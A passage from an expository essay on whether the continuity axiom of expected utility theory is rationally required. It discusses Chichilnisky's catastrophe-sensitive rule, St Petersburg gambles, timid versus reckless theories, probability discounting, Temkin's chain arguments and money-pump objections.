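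Stefánsson gives two reasons why the everyday examples don't settle the matter. First, people who go back for the £5 note may not think about the traffic at all, in which case their behaviour doesn't show how they weigh £5 against a chance of death. Second, even if they do weigh it, the fact that they take the risk doesn't make taking it rational, a point Stefánsson takes from the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. The examples show at most that a rational person may accept the risk. To defend continuity as a requirement of rationality, one has to show that it would be irrational to refuse it.

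The examples also need more care than they usually get, because staying at home carries some risk and money can buy safety. A person who cares about survival above all else could still walk to the shops for food, or recross the street for £5 towards a smoke alarm. The examples therefore need a gain that doesn't improve the person's chances of survival, such as a better choice of biscuits.

Still, a strict priority for survival looks strange in ordinary life. Nearly any two options differ at least slightly in their risk of death, so someone with this priority would choose between two films by comparing the accident rates on the way to the two cinemas. Their taste in films would matter only if the rates were exactly equal. Hardly anybody chooses this way. People who reject the gamble on a dollar and death may therefore be reacting to the word "death" and a worthless prize, without having the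 strict priority that their answer suggests. This possibility makes their answer weaker evidence against the axiom, but it doesn't show that the priority is irrational.

### Chichilnisky's alternative

Chichilnisky argues that the axiom is at fault. Experiments have repeatedly found that people violate expected utility theory, and she attributes many of these findings to a definition of rationality that excludes reasonable responses to rare catastrophes. She proves that monotone continuity is equivalent to what she calls insensitivity to rare events, which means that changing a gamble's outcomes on a sufficiently unlikely event never reverses a preference. Her own axiom instead requires that, for at least one pair of gambles, changing outcomes on arbitrarily unlikely events can reverse the preference.

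Together with her other axioms, this leads to a rule that adds two terms:

value = λ × (expected utility) + (1−λ) × (utility in the extreme tail)

Here λ is strictly between 0 and 1. In one of her examples, the second term is the limit of an option's utility as one moves along an endless line of possibilities. As a practical illustration, she describes an investor who maximises expected utility while also trying to minimise total losses in a catastrophe.

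The number of coin tosses up to the first tails again serves as an example. Suppose λ is 0.9, and a cent has utility 1, nothing 0 and death −100. The agent is first offered a cent, with death if the count exceeds 1,000. The expected utility is almost exactly 1, but the utility in the limit of large counts is −100. The offer's value is therefore about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1, which is worse than nothing, so the agent refuses, as Chichilnisky intends. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million makes no real difference.

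Another offer gives the agent a cent, with death if the count is exactly 30. The chance of death is about 1 in a billion, far higher than before. But every count above 30 gives a cent, so the tail term is 1, the offer's value is almost 1, and the agent accepts. It would also accept if death depended on a spinner with a known one-in-a-billion chance, because the rule averages the values of the two results. So the agent violates monotone continuity but satisfies the versions of the axiom that concern mixtures. Chichilnisky concludes that under her axiom no probability of death is acceptable for half a cent. That holds when death lies at the far end of an endless series, but the rule doesn't imply it for a plain, known chance of death, as in the original counterexample.

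### The St Petersburg gamble

Infinite stakes cause a different problem, which doesn't depend on intuitions about death. In the St Petersburg gamble, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so each stopping point adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the average payout. There are infinitely many stopping points, so the average is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play.

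An agent whose utility grows more slowly than money can place a modest value on the gamble. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the payout, the payout 2ⁿ has utility n. The expected utility is then 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, the utility of a sure $4. But larger prizes can make the expected utility infinite again. This happens if the payouts rise to $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, because their logarithms double each time (2, 4, 8, 16, …).

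The same trick works whenever utility has no upper limit. For each n, choose an outcome with a utility of at least 2ⁿ and let the agent receive it with probability 1/2ⁿ. Call this gamble S. Let M be an outcome with utility 10 and N an outcome with utility 0. Continuity requires some mixture βS + (1−β)N, with β above 0, to be worse than M. None is, and the proof doesn't need to assign S an infinite value:

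1. Cut S off after k tosses, so that it gives N if the coin hasn't landed tails by then. Each of the k tosses contributes at least 1, so the shortened gamble has an expected utility of at least k.
2. S is better than the shortened gamble, because it gives the same outcomes up to toss k and better ones afterwards.
3. By independence, a chance β of S, with N otherwise, is better than the same chance of the shortened gamble, which has an expected utility of at least β × k.
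4. If β is 1 in 1,000, a cut-off at 10,001 tosses gives at least 10.001, which beats M. A smaller β only requires a later cut-off.

Every mixture that gives S some chance, however small, is therefore better than M. The Archimedean version fails because no such mixture is worse than M, and the exact-indifference version fails because none is equally good. The closed-set version fails too, since the mixture is at least as good as M at every β above 0 but not at 0. Conversely, if utility has no lower limit, any chance of a St Petersburg gamble over worse and worse harms makes a mixture worse than every ordinary outcome.

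A limit on utility removes the problem. If no outcome has a utility above 100, the expected utility of S is at most 100 too. A 5% chance of S, with N otherwise, then has an expected utility of at most 5, so the agent prefers M. An expected-utility maximiser that compares infinite gambles of this kind and satisfies continuity must therefore have bounded utility, with all its utilities between two fixed numbers. Chichilnisky writes that Arrow and many others require bounded utility because they know of no other way to avoid the St Petersburg paradox.

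One can also decline to rank S at all. Nobody has the unlimited funds needed to offer it, and the basic form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. An agent with unbounded utility satisfies continuity over those gambles. The St Petersburg gamble therefore limits how far continuity can extend but doesn't affect the axiom's use for ordinary choices.

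### Timid and reckless agents

Bounded utility has a drawback even when every gamble is finite. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates it with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with probability about 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life. The chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

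Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good gambles are must have at least one of these properties:

- Timidity: for some payoff and some slight decrease in its probability, no increase in the payoff is large enough to compensate, however strictly one defines "slight".
- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff so large that getting it with that probability is better than the sure payoff.
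- Non-transitivity: some option A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The reasoning follows the devil's offers. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in probability. A finite number of slight decreases can reduce certainty to any positive probability. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket in the series is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

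An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if and only if its utility has no upper limit. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize is better than a sure payoff if the prize has more than a million times the utility, and such a prize always exists if utility is unbounded. If utility is bounded, the agent is timid. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't prevent recklessness unless it is strong enough to bound utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets cautious agents give less weight to a small chance of a good outcome, doesn't prevent it either. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the weight is still positive, so a large enough prize can compensate for the lower weight.

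A reckless agent can still satisfy continuity. Recklessness means that for any fixed probability of winning, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble worth taking. Continuity requires that, when the three options are fixed, the agent turns down the gamble if the probability of the best prize is positive but small enough. An agent with unbounded utility can meet both conditions as long as every payoff is finite.

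The conflict appears once an infinite payoff, such as an endless happy life, is possible. For any sure finite payoff and any tiny probability, a reckless agent prefers that probability of some enormous finite payoff to the sure one. It presumably likes the same probability of an infinite payoff even better. No chance of the infinite payoff is then small enough for the agent to choose the sure thing, so continuity fails, as it does with immortality and socks. Beckstead and Thomas call such an agent infinity-obsessed. Someone who wants both transitivity and continuity over infinite payoffs therefore has to accept timidity.

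Timidity also has odd results. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a mechanism has a 10% chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. A modified mechanism saves 10,000 lives when activated, but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. The modification looks like a clear improvement, because it adds 9,000 lives with a probability of 9.9% and loses one life with a probability of 0.1%. Each further modification keeps the 1% failure rate, multiplies the lives saved in case of success by 10, and subtracts one from the number saved in case of failure. After 1,000 modifications, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and saves nobody if it fails. Under a timid theory, the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives may be no worse than this. If it is no worse and betterness is transitive, at least one of the 1,000 modifications was not an improvement.

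Timidity also makes the value of an action depend on distant events that the action can't affect. Suppose the value of good lives has an upper limit, and so many good lives were lived long ago in remote galaxies that the total is already close to that limit. Then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty now would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, but they don't recommend recklessness either. They argue that recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles, which roughly require an agent to prefer an option that is sure to turn out better.

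In 2022 the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended "fanaticism", his name for nearly the same property as recklessness, arguing that avoiding it has worse consequences than accepting it. If he is right, an agent should have unbounded utility, and continuity can't hold for every gamble once St Petersburg gambles or infinite payoffs are allowed. But infinite stakes give no reason to reject the axiom if bounded utility is acceptable.

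### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid recklessness is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who recently defended the idea, calls it Nicolausian discounting. According to the summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting protects an agent from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward that he almost certainly won't deliver.

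Take an agent that ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in a million and otherwise maximises expected value. It can have a sure payoff worth 500, or a gamble that gives a prize worth 10⁹ with probability p and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, the agent would be indifferent when p is 1 in 2 million. With discounting, its choices look like this:

| Chance of the prize | Value of the gamble | Choice |
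|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | sure 500 |
| 1 in 2 million | 0 | sure 500 |
| just below 1 in a million | 0 | sure 500 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | gamble |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | gamble |

The value of the gamble jumps from 0 to 1,000 without passing through 500, so the exact-indifference version of the axiom fails. The Archimedean version holds for these three options, because a 1-in-10-million chance of the prize is worse than the sure 500 and a 1-in-100,000 chance is better.

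But the axiom also applies when one of the options is itself a gamble. Suppose the best option is a ticket worth 1,000 that gives exactly a 1-in-a-million chance of the prize. Mixing the ticket with any chance of nothing, however small, lowers the chance of the prize below the threshold, so the mixture is worth 0. No such mixture is better than the sure 500, so the Archimedean version fails as well. It still fails if the rule also ignores a chance of exactly 1 in a million. The ticket is then worth 0, but mixing it with any chance of getting the prize for certain gives a value above 1,000, so no such mixture is worse than the sure 500.

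The agent also violates independence. It prefers the ticket, worth 1,000, to the sure 500. If a coin toss decides whether it gets its chosen option or nothing, the ticket's chance of winning falls to 1 in 2 million and its value to 0. The sure 500 becomes a gamble worth 250, so the agent now prefers that option.

Discounting leads an agent to accept a 1-in-2-million chance of death for a cent, because it treats any chance below the threshold as zero. Its choices then depend on whether it considers risks separately or together. A million road crossings, each with this risk, together carry about a 39% chance of death. The agent ignores the danger if it decides about each crossing separately, but not if it decides about all of them at once.

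Beckstead and Thomas raise a related problem about how finely to describe outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. An agent that lists these ways separately would ignore them all.

To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas formulate a more careful rule, tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. The agent orders a gamble's payoffs from worst to best and sets aside a small slice of probability at each end, here one millionth. It compares gambles by the average of what remains and uses the extreme slices only to break ties. After trimming, a prize with a chance of 1.5 in a million keeps a chance of about 0.5 in a million, which is worth about 500. The gamble's value now rises gradually with the chance of the prize, without a jump at the threshold.

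The tie-breaker still prevents exact indifference. When the trimmed averages of the gamble and the sure 500 are equal, the agent looks at the extreme slices and chooses the gamble, because its best slice contains the prize worth 10⁹. At any lower chance of the prize, the gamble's trimmed average is below 500 and the agent takes the sure payoff. Without the tie-breaker, the agent's preferences satisfy all three mixture versions of continuity, but it is also indifferent between nothing and a free 1-in-2-million chance of the prize.

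## Do chains of acceptable gambles lead to an unacceptable one?

Many people who refuse any risk of disaster for a trivial gain will accept gambles in which both the gain and the possible loss are small. In 2001, Larry Temkin argued that these two attitudes conflict. If a long series of small losses ends in disaster, accepting a gamble at each step seems to commit a person to risking the disaster itself.

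### Easy and extreme cases

In a series of outcomes from A to Z, each can be only slightly worse than the one before, even though Z is a disaster. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2005) describes Temkin's example, a series of annual incomes that starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero.

Continuity is easier to accept for three neighbours in the series. For example, someone who earns $500,000 might be offered a gamble between $500,001 and $499,999. Temkin finds it plausible that some probability of gaining a dollar would exactly make up for the risk of losing one.

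In the extreme case, the possible gain is just as small but everything is at risk. For example, someone who earns $1,000,000 might have the chance to earn $1,000,001, with a small risk of earning nothing. Temkin finds it plausible that no risk is small enough to make this gamble worth taking.

Continuity therefore seems to hold in the easy cases and fail in the extreme one. These judgements conflict if one also accepts that indifference is transitive and that replacing a prize in a gamble with an equally good one gives an equally good gamble. The second assumption, called substitution, follows from independence.

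### How the risks compound

Suppose that an agent's indifference probability is 90% in every easy case. Then

B ∼ 0.9A + 0.1C

C ∼ 0.9B + 0.1D

Substitution allows the agent to replace C in the first gamble with the gamble on B and D. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives

B ∼ 0.9A + 0.09B + 0.01D

The new gamble has a 9% chance of giving B, which the agent could have had anyway. Independence allows us to cancel this part. The other two chances, 90% and 1%, then have to be scaled up to total 100%, which means dividing each by 0.91:

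B ∼ 0.989A + 0.011D

So the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with about a 98.9% chance of A and a 1.1% chance of D. Repeating the procedure gives a gamble between A and E, then A and F, and eventually A and Z. For each gamble, the table gives the chance of the worst outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and B. The last column gives the same chance for an agent whose indifference probability in every easy case is 50%.

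| Worst outcome | 90% in every easy case | 50% in every easy case |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 50% |
| D | 1.1% | 33% |
| E | 1 in 820 | 25% |
| F | 1 in 7,381 | 20% |
| Z | about 1 in 10²³ | 4% |

Utilities explain why the columns differ. If the agent is indifferent at 90%, a 90% chance of gaining the utility difference between A and B balances a 10% chance of losing the difference between B and C. The drop in utility from B to C must therefore be nine times the drop from A to B. If the first drop is 1 unit, the next two are 9 and 81, and so on. The highest acceptable chance of the worst outcome is the first drop divided by the total drop from A to that outcome. For D, this is 1/(1 + 9 + 81) = 1/91, or about 1.1%.

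At 50%, all the drops are equal. There are 25 steps from A to Z, so the acceptable chance of Z is 1/25, or 4%.

### What the easy cases assume

An agent that is indifferent at 50% in every easy case has in effect judged that Z is only 25 times as far below A as B is. Given that judgment, a 4% chance of Z is acceptable in exchange for the slight improvement from B to A, even though it sounds outrageous. If Z is really a disaster, the agent should have demanded better odds in at least one of the easy cases.

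An agent that is indifferent at 90% every time does treat Z as a disaster. For this agent, the step from Y to Z loses about 8 × 10²² times as much utility as the step from A to B. The last step can therefore look small only when compared with the steps just before it or measured in something other than utility, such as dollars.

Temkin's income series is much longer, so the agent needs far less caution at each step. With a million one-dollar steps and an indifference probability of exactly 50%, the acceptable chance of losing everything for an extra dollar is 1 in a million. If the indifference probability is 50.001%, each drop in utility is only 0.004% larger than the one before, but over a million steps this reduces the acceptable chance to about 1 in 6 × 10²¹. Hardly anybody could tell a 50% chance from a 50.001% chance by introspection, so judgements about easy cases show only that the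 acceptable risk of ruin is above zero, and give very little indication of its size.

### The flaw in Temkin's proof

Utilities can illustrate the argument, but they can't prove it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that Temkin uses them in his proof, a move they call "worse than question-begging". The proof gives every outcome and gamble a number, and assumes that a gamble's number is its expected utility. These assumptions already imply continuity in every case, easy or extreme, because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. For example, 7 lies between 10 and 2, and equals 5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 2. Someone who refuses the extreme gamble will therefore reject the assumptions before the chain begins.

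They then give a proof that uses only the easy cases, substitution and the transitivity of indifference. It works for any indifference probabilities below 100%. With five outcomes and 90% throughout, it goes as follows:

1. The easy cases give B ∼ 0.9A + 0.1C, C ∼ 0.9B + 0.1D and D ∼ 0.9C + 0.1E.
2. Replacing D in the gamble for C gives C ∼ 0.9B + 0.09C + 0.01E.
3. Replacing C in the gamble for B gives B ∼ 0.9A + 0.09B + 0.009C + 0.001E.

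So B is as good as a gamble that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of E and whose best outcome, A, is only slightly better than B. With 26 outcomes, the chance of Z is 1 in 10²⁴.

This result falls slightly short of the continuity axiom, which calls for a mixture of A and E alone, because the gamble in step 3 also contains B and C. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge the gap but find the result just as counterintuitive, since the agent still risks disaster for a slight improvement. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen proved a stronger result in 2012. Stefánsson summarises this line of work as showing that independence and transitivity extend continuity from neighbouring outcomes to all outcomes.

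Jensen didn't think his result helped Temkin. It depends only on the order of the outcomes from best to worst, whereas Temkin's judgements are about the size of gains and losses. According to Jensen, Temkin relies on two incompatible ideas of how value adds up, and under either idea, one of the conflicting principles is no longer plausible. He concluded that the result is an unsurprising consequence of expected utility theory.

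The income series shows how this might work. If small losses add up, so that losing a million dollars is some finite number of times as bad as losing one, it is hard to see why a sufficiently tiny chance of the large loss should outweigh an almost certain gain of one dollar. Thinking of losses this way makes the easy cases persuasive. The extreme case is persuasive if one thinks instead that ruin is worse than any number of small losses put together. A series of small losses then can't lead to ruin, so at least one step in the series isn't small.

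Temkin has written at length about the appeal of both ideas. In a review of Temkin's 2012 book, *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut describes its main theme as the trade-offs people make between quantity and quality. The number of days somebody is in pain matters, but many people also think one harm can be worse than another that lasts just as long. Jensen's diagnosis explains why the principles conflict, but someone drawn to both ideas still has to decide which to give up.

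### Giving up substitution

Temkin thought it was hard to deny the substitution principle, which allows us to swap two different prizes in a gamble if they are equally good. He compared it to a basic principle of logic. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that he confused it with the logical principle that we can swap two names for the same thing in a sentence. Swapping two different prizes can be wrong even if they are equally good.

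The philosopher G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. If so, swapping one part for another that is equally good by itself could change the value of the whole. A left shoe, for instance, is worth more to someone who has the right one. But the agent gets only one of the prizes in a gamble, so the prizes can't combine in this way.

The economist Maurice Allais gave a better reason for doubt. Like the agent with the certainty bonus, someone who likes safety may violate substitution by finding a sure $1,000 as good as a 90% chance of $3,000, but preferring the chance of $3,000 once a coin toss makes both options risky.

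Allais's examples depend on a large gap between the prizes, here $3,000 and nothing. To avoid this, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give another version of their proof, which works down from the top of the series. At each stage, they replace the worst outcome in the gamble with a mixture of that outcome's two neighbours, so the prizes in each substituted mixture are close in value. They admit that substitution might still fail for some less obvious reason.

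They also show that the argument can do without substitution. This requires a stronger principle about easy cases, which covers gambles as well as outcomes: if C is slightly worse than B, and a gamble is slightly worse than C, then C is as good as some mixture of B and that gamble. It also requires that anything exactly as good as C is slightly worse than B, if C is. With five outcomes, the steps are:

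1. D is as good as some mixture of C and E. Call this mixture G.
2. D is slightly worse than C, so G is slightly worse than C too.
3. C is therefore as good as some mixture of B and G. Call this mixture H.
4. C is slightly worse than B, so H is slightly worse than B too.
5. B is therefore as good as some mixture of A and H.

H contains some chance of G, and G contains some chance of E, so the agent has again accepted a risk of E for a slight improvement on B, this time without substituting one prize for another inside a gamble.

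A critic can object to step 2. G may be as good as D overall, but it carries a risk of E and D doesn't. Someone who worries about disasters might accept the strengthened principle for sure outcomes but reject it for gambles that could end in disaster. They would then have to explain why they will risk getting D but not G, which they consider equally good.

Stefánsson rejects independence for other reasons but reaches much the same conclusion. He considers someone who wants to maximise a quantity that varies smoothly, such as lifetime income. Take a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise. Replacing C with D makes the gamble slightly worse, but it seems that a somewhat higher chance of A should make up for this. The same reasoning lets E replace D, and so on down to Z. B is as good as the original gamble on A and C, so by transitivity it is as good as some gamble on A and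 Z.

A similar principle about replacing the best prize with a better one yields the full continuity axiom. Giving up substitution is therefore not enough to avoid the extreme gamble. One must also deny that, at some point in the series, better odds can make up for a slightly worse bad outcome.

### Giving up transitivity

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz had the impression from Temkin's argument that he considered transitivity the weakest of the principles. In later work, Temkin discusses "essentially comparative" views, on which an outcome's value depends partly on what one compares it with. These views threaten transitivity because different considerations may matter when comparing X with Y than when comparing X with W. He concludes that we need to rethink our understanding of the good, but concedes that it is unclear how to proceed.

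An agent that escapes this way finds B as good as the gamble on A and C, that gamble as good as the one on A and D, and so on, but prefers B to the gamble on A and Z. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider this a desperate measure and don't discuss it further.

One problem is that somebody could exploit the agent. Gustafsson (2022) describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays to get A back. A trader could exploit the agent in Temkin's series in a similar way. The agent starts with B, and the trader offers it one cent for each move to the next gamble in the series. The agent is indifferent between each gamble and the next, so it accepts each time. After 24 trades, it has 24 cents and the gamble on A and Z. It would rather have B than run this risk, so it pays the trader a dollar to get B back and ends up 76 cents poorer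 than when it started.

Giving up transitivity may not even avoid the extreme gamble, because the five-step proof doesn't use it. The proof instead assumes that if C is slightly worse than B, so is anything exactly as good as C. Someone who gives up transitivity would probably reject this assumption too, since it also lets one option replace another in comparisons. But rejecting it is a further disadvantage, because it is odd to accept that C is slightly worse than B and that H is exactly as good as C while denying that H is slightly worse than B.

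### Rejecting an easy case

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the easy cases are at fault. People compare outcomes with each other, but they also sort them into categories, such as satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and a series that leads from a high income to ruin must cross from one to the other.

Suppose that $40,000 is the lowest satisfactory income, and someone who earns exactly that is offered a gamble that pays either $40,001 or $39,999. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue that it needn't be irrational to refuse, however good the odds, because the person would be risking a guaranteed satisfactory life for a trivial gain. Continuity then fails for these three incomes. This one failure breaks the chain, because no gamble between the other two incomes can be substituted for $40,000.

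The philosopher Peter Vallentyne objected that it seems irrational to care so much about the border when the outcomes on either side differ so little. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz grant that this makes the case different from one with a real disaster, but they still find the refusal intuitive.

The refusal has much larger consequences if the person also satisfies independence. Suppose that continuity holds for all incomes from $40,000 up. Then $40,001 is as good as some gamble between $1 million and $40,000. If the person would accept a tiny risk of $39,999 for $1 million, they must accept an even smaller one for this gamble, and therefore for $40,001. But they refuse every such risk for $40,001, so someone who earns $40,000 must turn down an almost certain $1 million if it carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of earning a dollar less, a choice hardly anyone would defend.

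One can also argue that the chain breaks because a disaster is infinitely worse than any satisfactory outcome, so no finite series of slight losses could lead from one to the other. For an agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, this is equivalent to rejecting an easy case, because by Hausner's theorem such an agent can violate continuity only through lexicographic preferences.

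Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that such preferences let the smallest loss on the more important standard outweigh any gain on the others. If that standard has only two values, such as 1 for life and 0 for death, every difference between outcomes is large. But gambles can have any expected value between 0 and 1, so a tiny loss in expected value on that standard would still outweigh any gain on the others.

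Income also fits this approach awkwardly. It affects food, housing, travel and entertainment, and people trade these off against each other even though some matter more than others. There is no obvious dollar whose loss is infinitely worse than the loss of the dollar before it.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use vagueness to address part of this problem. Nobody can say exactly which income is the lowest satisfactory one. They compare the argument to the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains leaves a single grain, which isn't a heap. The principle that one grain makes no difference looks plausible because it isn't definitely false for any particular grain. Similarly, continuity in easy cases may look plausible because no three neighbouring incomes are a definite counterexample.

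This explains how the principle could be false without anyone noticing where it fails, but it doesn't show that the principle is false. That still depends on a person refusing every gamble across the border between satisfactory and unsatisfactory incomes. If that border is gradual, its effect on the person's choices could be gradual too. A person might demand somewhat better odds at $42,000, much better ones at $40,000, and somewhat better ones again at $38,000. This person cares about having a satisfactory income but has an indifference probability at every step, so no step breaks the chain.

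Stefánsson shows that refusing easy gambles doesn't always stop the chain from reaching a gamble that risks catastrophe. Suppose only Z is catastrophic, and the agent rejects continuity only for X, Y and Z. B is still as good as some gamble on A and C. If better odds of A can always make up for a slightly worse bad outcome, repeating that trade-off leads step by step from this gamble to one on A and Z. To block the chain, Stefánsson also restricts the trade-off to outcomes that aren't catastrophic.

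He then asks whether someone who accepts both restrictions could still risk a catastrophe for a large enough gain. His example has ten outcomes, numbered from 1, the catastrophe, to 10, the best. The agent accepts a small enough risk of catastrophe only if it stands to rise by at least seven places. It will therefore take some risk to get from 3 to 10, but none to get from 4 to 10.

This compromise requires the agent to violate independence. Under Stefánsson's conditions, continuity still holds among outcomes 2 to 10, so outcome 4 is as good as some mixture of outcomes 10 and 3. Outcome 3 is as good as some mixture of outcome 10 and the catastrophe. If independence held, substituting that mixture for outcome 3 would make outcome 4 as good as a mixture of outcome 10 and the catastrophe, which the agent was supposed to reject. Stefánsson can accept the compromise because he doesn't assume independence,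 but someone who wants to give up only continuity can't.

### Accepting the extreme gamble

The remaining option is to accept that some risk of Z is worth taking for a slight improvement. This keeps all four axioms but requires abandoning a strong intuition about disasters.

The risk an agent should accept at the end of the chain depends on the indifference probabilities in the easy cases. If each of these is 90% from A to Z, the risk is about 1 in 10²³. Someone who had taken that gamble 200,000 times a second since the Big Bang would by now expect about one disaster. People have no experience of such odds and may react as they would to a risk they can imagine, such as 1 in 1,000. An agent that accepts a risk of 1 in 10²³ can still refuse a risk of 1 in 1,000.

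Someone who is sure that a 4% chance of Z is unacceptable can infer that 50% is the wrong indifference probability in at least one of the easy cases. They can keep continuity and demand better odds at some of the steps.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that a risk can be reasonable to take and also reasonable to refuse, the same objection they make to the argument from everyday risks of death. They also consider repeated refusals. Suppose each gamble offers an extra dollar at a 1-in-6 × 10²¹ risk of ruin, the figure from the income series. Somebody who turns down a million of these gambles gives up an almost certain $1 million to avoid a total risk of about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁵. Many people who would refuse a single gamble would still consider this a bad policy.

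They reply that a single decision can be reasonable even if it would be unreasonable to decide that way every time. This defends a person who faces the extreme gamble once. It is a much weaker defense of someone who faces small risks of disaster every day, because their separate refusals add up to deciding that way every time.

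## Does an agent that violates continuity lose anything?

An agent that refuses every small risk of ruin can give up a lot of money over time, but by its own ranking, avoiding those risks was worth the money. A more damaging criticism would be that its preferences lead it to give something up for nothing. Philosophers use an argument called a money pump to make this criticism of other preferences.

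### A certain loss

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job candidate who has cyclic preferences among three professorships that differ in pay and prestige. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

The candidate takes this loss whatever his luck, but only because he doesn't look ahead. If he saw where the offers were leading, he could refuse the first change. Gustafsson therefore requires a money pump to work on an agent that knows all the offers in advance, and he constructs more elaborate schemes that meet this condition. He finds the resulting arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but says he can find only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity.

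### An almost certain loss

The argument for continuity involves a single trade. Suppose the ruin-averse investor holds a gamble that has a 99.9999% chance of paying $30 and otherwise leads to ruin. A trader offers to exchange it for a sure $29.

1. The investor prefers $30 to $20, and would still prefer it after paying a dollar, so it prefers a sure $29 to a sure $20.
2. It prefers a sure $20 to any gamble between $30 and ruin.
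3. By transitivity, it prefers the sure $29 to its gamble, so it accepts the trade.

The investor has now paid a dollar to remove a one-in-a-million risk of ruin, and the trade did remove it. The investor is very likely a dollar worse off than if it had kept the gamble, but this isn't certain, because the gamble might have led to ruin.

Gustafsson is troubled that the price doesn't fall with the risk. An agent that counts ruin as a loss of a million dollars would pay about $1 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of ruin, but only a tenth of a cent to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The investor would pay the full dollar to remove either risk, or even a one-in-a-trillion risk. So the trader can bring the chance that the investor gets nothing for the dollar as close to 100% as he likes.

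A similar scheme works on an agent that won't give up any chance of something wonderful. Suppose the agent prefers any chance of immortality, with red socks otherwise, to green socks, and prefers green socks to red socks plus a dollar. If it has red socks and a dollar, it will then pay the dollar for a one-in-a-trillion chance of immortality. If it ranks immortality lexicographically above money, it will also buy a second chance, and a third. A trader who sells it a million of these chances collects $1 million and has about a one-in-a-million chance of having to supply immortality.

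Gustafsson needs an extra premise to conclude that these agents are irrational, which he calls the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. Roughly, a rational agent never pays a fixed amount for a deal that is arbitrarily likely to leave it with what it already had, minus the payment. He grants that this may be less plausible than the principle that a rational agent avoids sure losses, but still finds it compelling.

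One objection is that the payment makes sense if ruin is infinitely worse than losing a dollar. Gustafsson replies that an agent with this preference should be willing to pay any finite amount for the slightest change in probability, which seems fanatical. He adds in a note that infinite differences in preference may justify this behaviour, but that the argument seems compelling for agents that have no rationally permissible differences of this kind.

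This proviso greatly weakens the argument. By Hausner's theorem, an agent that satisfies the other three axioms can violate continuity only by ranking one concern infinitely far above another. To show that such an agent is irrational, one would first need a separate reason to reject infinite differences, and that reason would already be enough to establish continuity. The trades do illustrate what an infinite difference commits an agent to.

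### Why a lexicographic agent is hard to exploit

The trader can charge the investor to remove a risk it already bears. To make the investor's loss certain, the trader would then have to get the investor to take the risky gamble back, and charge again to remove it. On the investor's two-entry list, the sure $29 has a first entry of 0 and the gamble has a first entry of −0.000001. Adding money to the gamble raises only the second entry, so the investor will refuse to take the gamble back even with a million-dollar bonus.

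The forum post *Money pumping* gives a short proof that covers every agent of this kind. Suppose an agent holds a gamble that gives A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. A trader offers to swap it for a gamble on the same coin that gives C for heads and D for tails. If C is no better than A and D is no better than B, independence implies that neither changing A to C nor changing B to D improves the gamble, so the agent doesn't prefer the trader's offer. If the agent does prefer the offer, C must be better than A or D better than B, so the agent ends up better off than if it had never traded for at least one way the coin can land.

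The same reasoning applies at every later draw, so no series of trades is certain to leave the agent worse off. The proof uses completeness, transitivity and independence. The post originally assumed continuity as well, but according to a note added later, the results don't need it.

Gustafsson draws the same conclusion about a rule called stochastic leximin, which compares gambles by their chance of the worst outcome, then, if those are equal, by their chance of the next worst, and so on. Continuity is the only axiom this rule violates, and no trader can lead an agent that follows it into a sure loss. For this he cites an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk.

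An agent that also violates independence has no such protection. One example is the agent that adds a $20 bonus to the value of any certain outcome. Suppose it holds a ticket that gives a 95% chance of $100 if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. It knows that a trader will make two offers. Before the toss, the trader will offer to leave for $1. If the agent declines and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer a sure $90 in exchange for the 95% chance of $100.

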